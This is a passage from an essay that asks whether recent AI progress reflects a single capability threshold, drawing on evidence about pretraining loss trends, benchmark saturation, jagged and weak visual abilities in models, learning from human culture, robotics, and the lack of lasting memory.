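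The gain did not reach every developer at once either. In a 2026 comment (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist split the index by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Nostalgebraist thinks the best explanation is that the two companies adopted the same technique at different times. That looks like a real but limited threshold. It raised a group of related skills by about a year's worth of progress, and then improvement continued at a faster rate than before.

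### A faster fall in pretraining loss

*Pretraining* is the stage at which a language model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one half, its loss on that word is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. Better predictions bring the loss closer to zero. *Perplexity* expresses the same quantity on a different scale. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely words.

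OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believes loss measures something fundamental. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the varied techniques of modern AI mostly use the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a system to predict a very large body of data. Loss would then have roughly the same role in AI as information capacity has in Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory of the brain.

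OpenAI measured the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code, and Pachocki published the results. METR, which tests AI systems, analysed 13 of these results. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next word used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

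This change is striking, but a trend can steepen without a threshold. The graph plots loss against time, while a threshold concerns how loss responds to inputs such as computing power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that loss falls by 0.05 each time a developer multiplies its effective computing power by ten. If the time needed for each tenfold increase shrinks from two years to four months, the yearly fall in loss rises from 0.025 to 0.15. The trend becomes six times as steep, even though each tenfold increase lowers loss by the same amount as before.

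The sudden drop may reflect a backlog of ordinary improvements. The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is true, but offers it as the one that others must improve on.

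Part of the change could also come from how it was measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into pieces, and notes that the sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that measurement explains the whole pattern. The new way of dividing text came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could not easily explain a break in 2026.

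More important for the threshold explanation, the faster fall in loss did not bring a matching rise in what models could do. In December 2026 three METR researchers noted that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break when loss began falling faster, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss had earlier barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet reasoning models greatly raised test scores in that period.

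The METR researchers suggest that a model's results depend on at least two things: how well it predicts text and how well it uses a long stretch of its own reasoning. OpenAI's models have improved in one or the other at different times. If this hypothesis is right, ability already has two partly separate sources. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan has also published Anthropic's losses, which seem to have fallen faster in 2026 too, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

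### From 5% to 97.6% in 14 months

Some benchmark scores have risen from near zero to nearly 100% in little more than a year. When Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

Even a steady increase in ability would have produced a steep curve. In the type of model that Epoch AI uses to combine mathematics tests, the chance of solving a problem is

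1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the AI and b is the difficulty of the problem. If all the problems were equally difficult and θ rose by the same amount every month, the scores would have been as follows.

| Months after July 2025 | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 3.5 | 22% |
| 7 | 59% |
| 10.5 | 89% |
| 14 | 98% |

More than two-thirds of the rise happens in the middle seven months, with no change in the pace of improvement. A test can therefore look hopeless one year and easy the next while ability rises smoothly. Epoch AI found that progress in mathematics did speed up with reasoning models, even after allowing for the difficulty of the questions. But a rise in mathematics alone, however steep, does not show a rise across unrelated tasks.

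### Where AI still fails

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. It calls such a profile *jagged* and proposes that developers measure it. If abilities had all risen together past a threshold, the best models should now be reliable on easy tasks of every kind.

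OpenAI found this pattern in its own laboratory. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its AI agents complete research work without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. It also reports that estimated success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

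The gap between 79% and 25% may only mean that writing that code is harder, so it does not prove that agents lack a particular ability. People make progress more gradual by doing the work that agents often fail at. If a project needs both kinds of work, agents working alone will finish it about 20% of the time, assuming the two chances are independent. If engineers write the difficult code, the project can still benefit from agents that monitor the training.

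Visual perception is a clearer case of one weak ability. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people usually find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. But when a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, it succeeded on an average of only 86% of the groups. Visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped far less with images than with text.

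These errors cluster on certain questions rather than occurring at random. If a model had an equal 2% chance of failing at every attempt, it would get all 16 attempts right only 72% of the time. The best models did better than that because they failed the same questions repeatedly. We would expect this pattern if some specific part were missing or weak.

The test also exaggerates the weakness. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one recent model had already got wrong, and 58% of them include an image, so many of the errors were bound to involve vision. People make mistakes on these questions too. Individual volunteers answered 91% of the original ones correctly, and they weren't asked to repeat each one 16 times.

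Other tests point to the same cause, however. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual puzzles. Errors in perception accounted for 53% of them, errors in inferring what the picture did not show for 41%, and errors in abstract reasoning for only 5%. When at least five models failed the same puzzle, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. Models from different companies therefore share the weakness, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one company's training.

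AI models' visual abilities have improved unevenly as the models have become more capable in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides vision into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra came first or joint first in 14 of them, but it was behind Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colour. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tested models on tasks that require the viewer to scan an image systematically, such as counting its separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may already be smaller.

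AI has gained abilities in almost the opposite order from animals. Our ancestors could see well for hundreds of millions of years before anyone did mathematics, while AI reached research-level mathematics before it could reliably count the mugs in an image. This fits the idea that intelligence combines partly separate abilities better than the idea that a single ability improves all the others.

### What AI inherits from people

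AI has also received some of the likely human preconditions without having to develop them, most obviously language, and then the enormous store of knowledge that people have written down. This is central to the argument of Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues in *Science* (2025). *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which help people use information that others have gathered. On this view, it is a mistake to think of the models mainly as intelligent agents, because much of their power comes from human culture.

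In an experiment with small models, choosing and cleaning the inherited record of human culture did more than improving the learner. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public collections of text from each year, and measured how much computing power each combination needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and better models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Companies train with vastly more computing power, so their ratio may be different.

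The cultural view is less convincing if it means that AI can only pass on what people already know. Kelly and colleagues mention recent AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That work was not already in the written record. Reinforcement learning lets models try things and keep what succeeds, as individual learning does for animals. AI now combines inherited knowledge with discovery, the combination that produced cumulative culture in humans. It also starts with plenty worth copying, so it avoids the start-up problem early hominins faced.

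### What AI still has to acquire

Text contains much less about how to move a hand than about how to solve an equation, so machines have learned little physical skill from it. Robots have started to draw on general knowledge, though. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data (*π0.5*). The system had learned from about 400 hours of work by mobile robots, together with images and text from the web and data from other robots. It still made mistakes that a person would not. People and factories already do physical work, so AI can contribute to technology without this skill, but it cannot yet replace everyone who does that work.

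Lasting memory is harder for AI systems to borrow. Developers usually fix a model's parameters before releasing it, and products save notes from earlier conversations for the model to reread. These notes preserve facts better than skill. OpenAI's results are indirect evidence of this difficulty. In October 2026, its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but 35% of those that would take four to eight. Longer tasks are also harder in other ways, so memory may explain only part of the drop. Success on the four-to-eight-hour tasks had nearly tripled since March.

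Among the abilities AI lacks, lasting memory is the most likely to create a threshold of its own. If an AI system could turn each day's experience into lasting skill, its developer could copy that skill exactly into millions of other systems. The effect might still be gradual if early versions of such memory were unreliable or people had to check what each system had learned.
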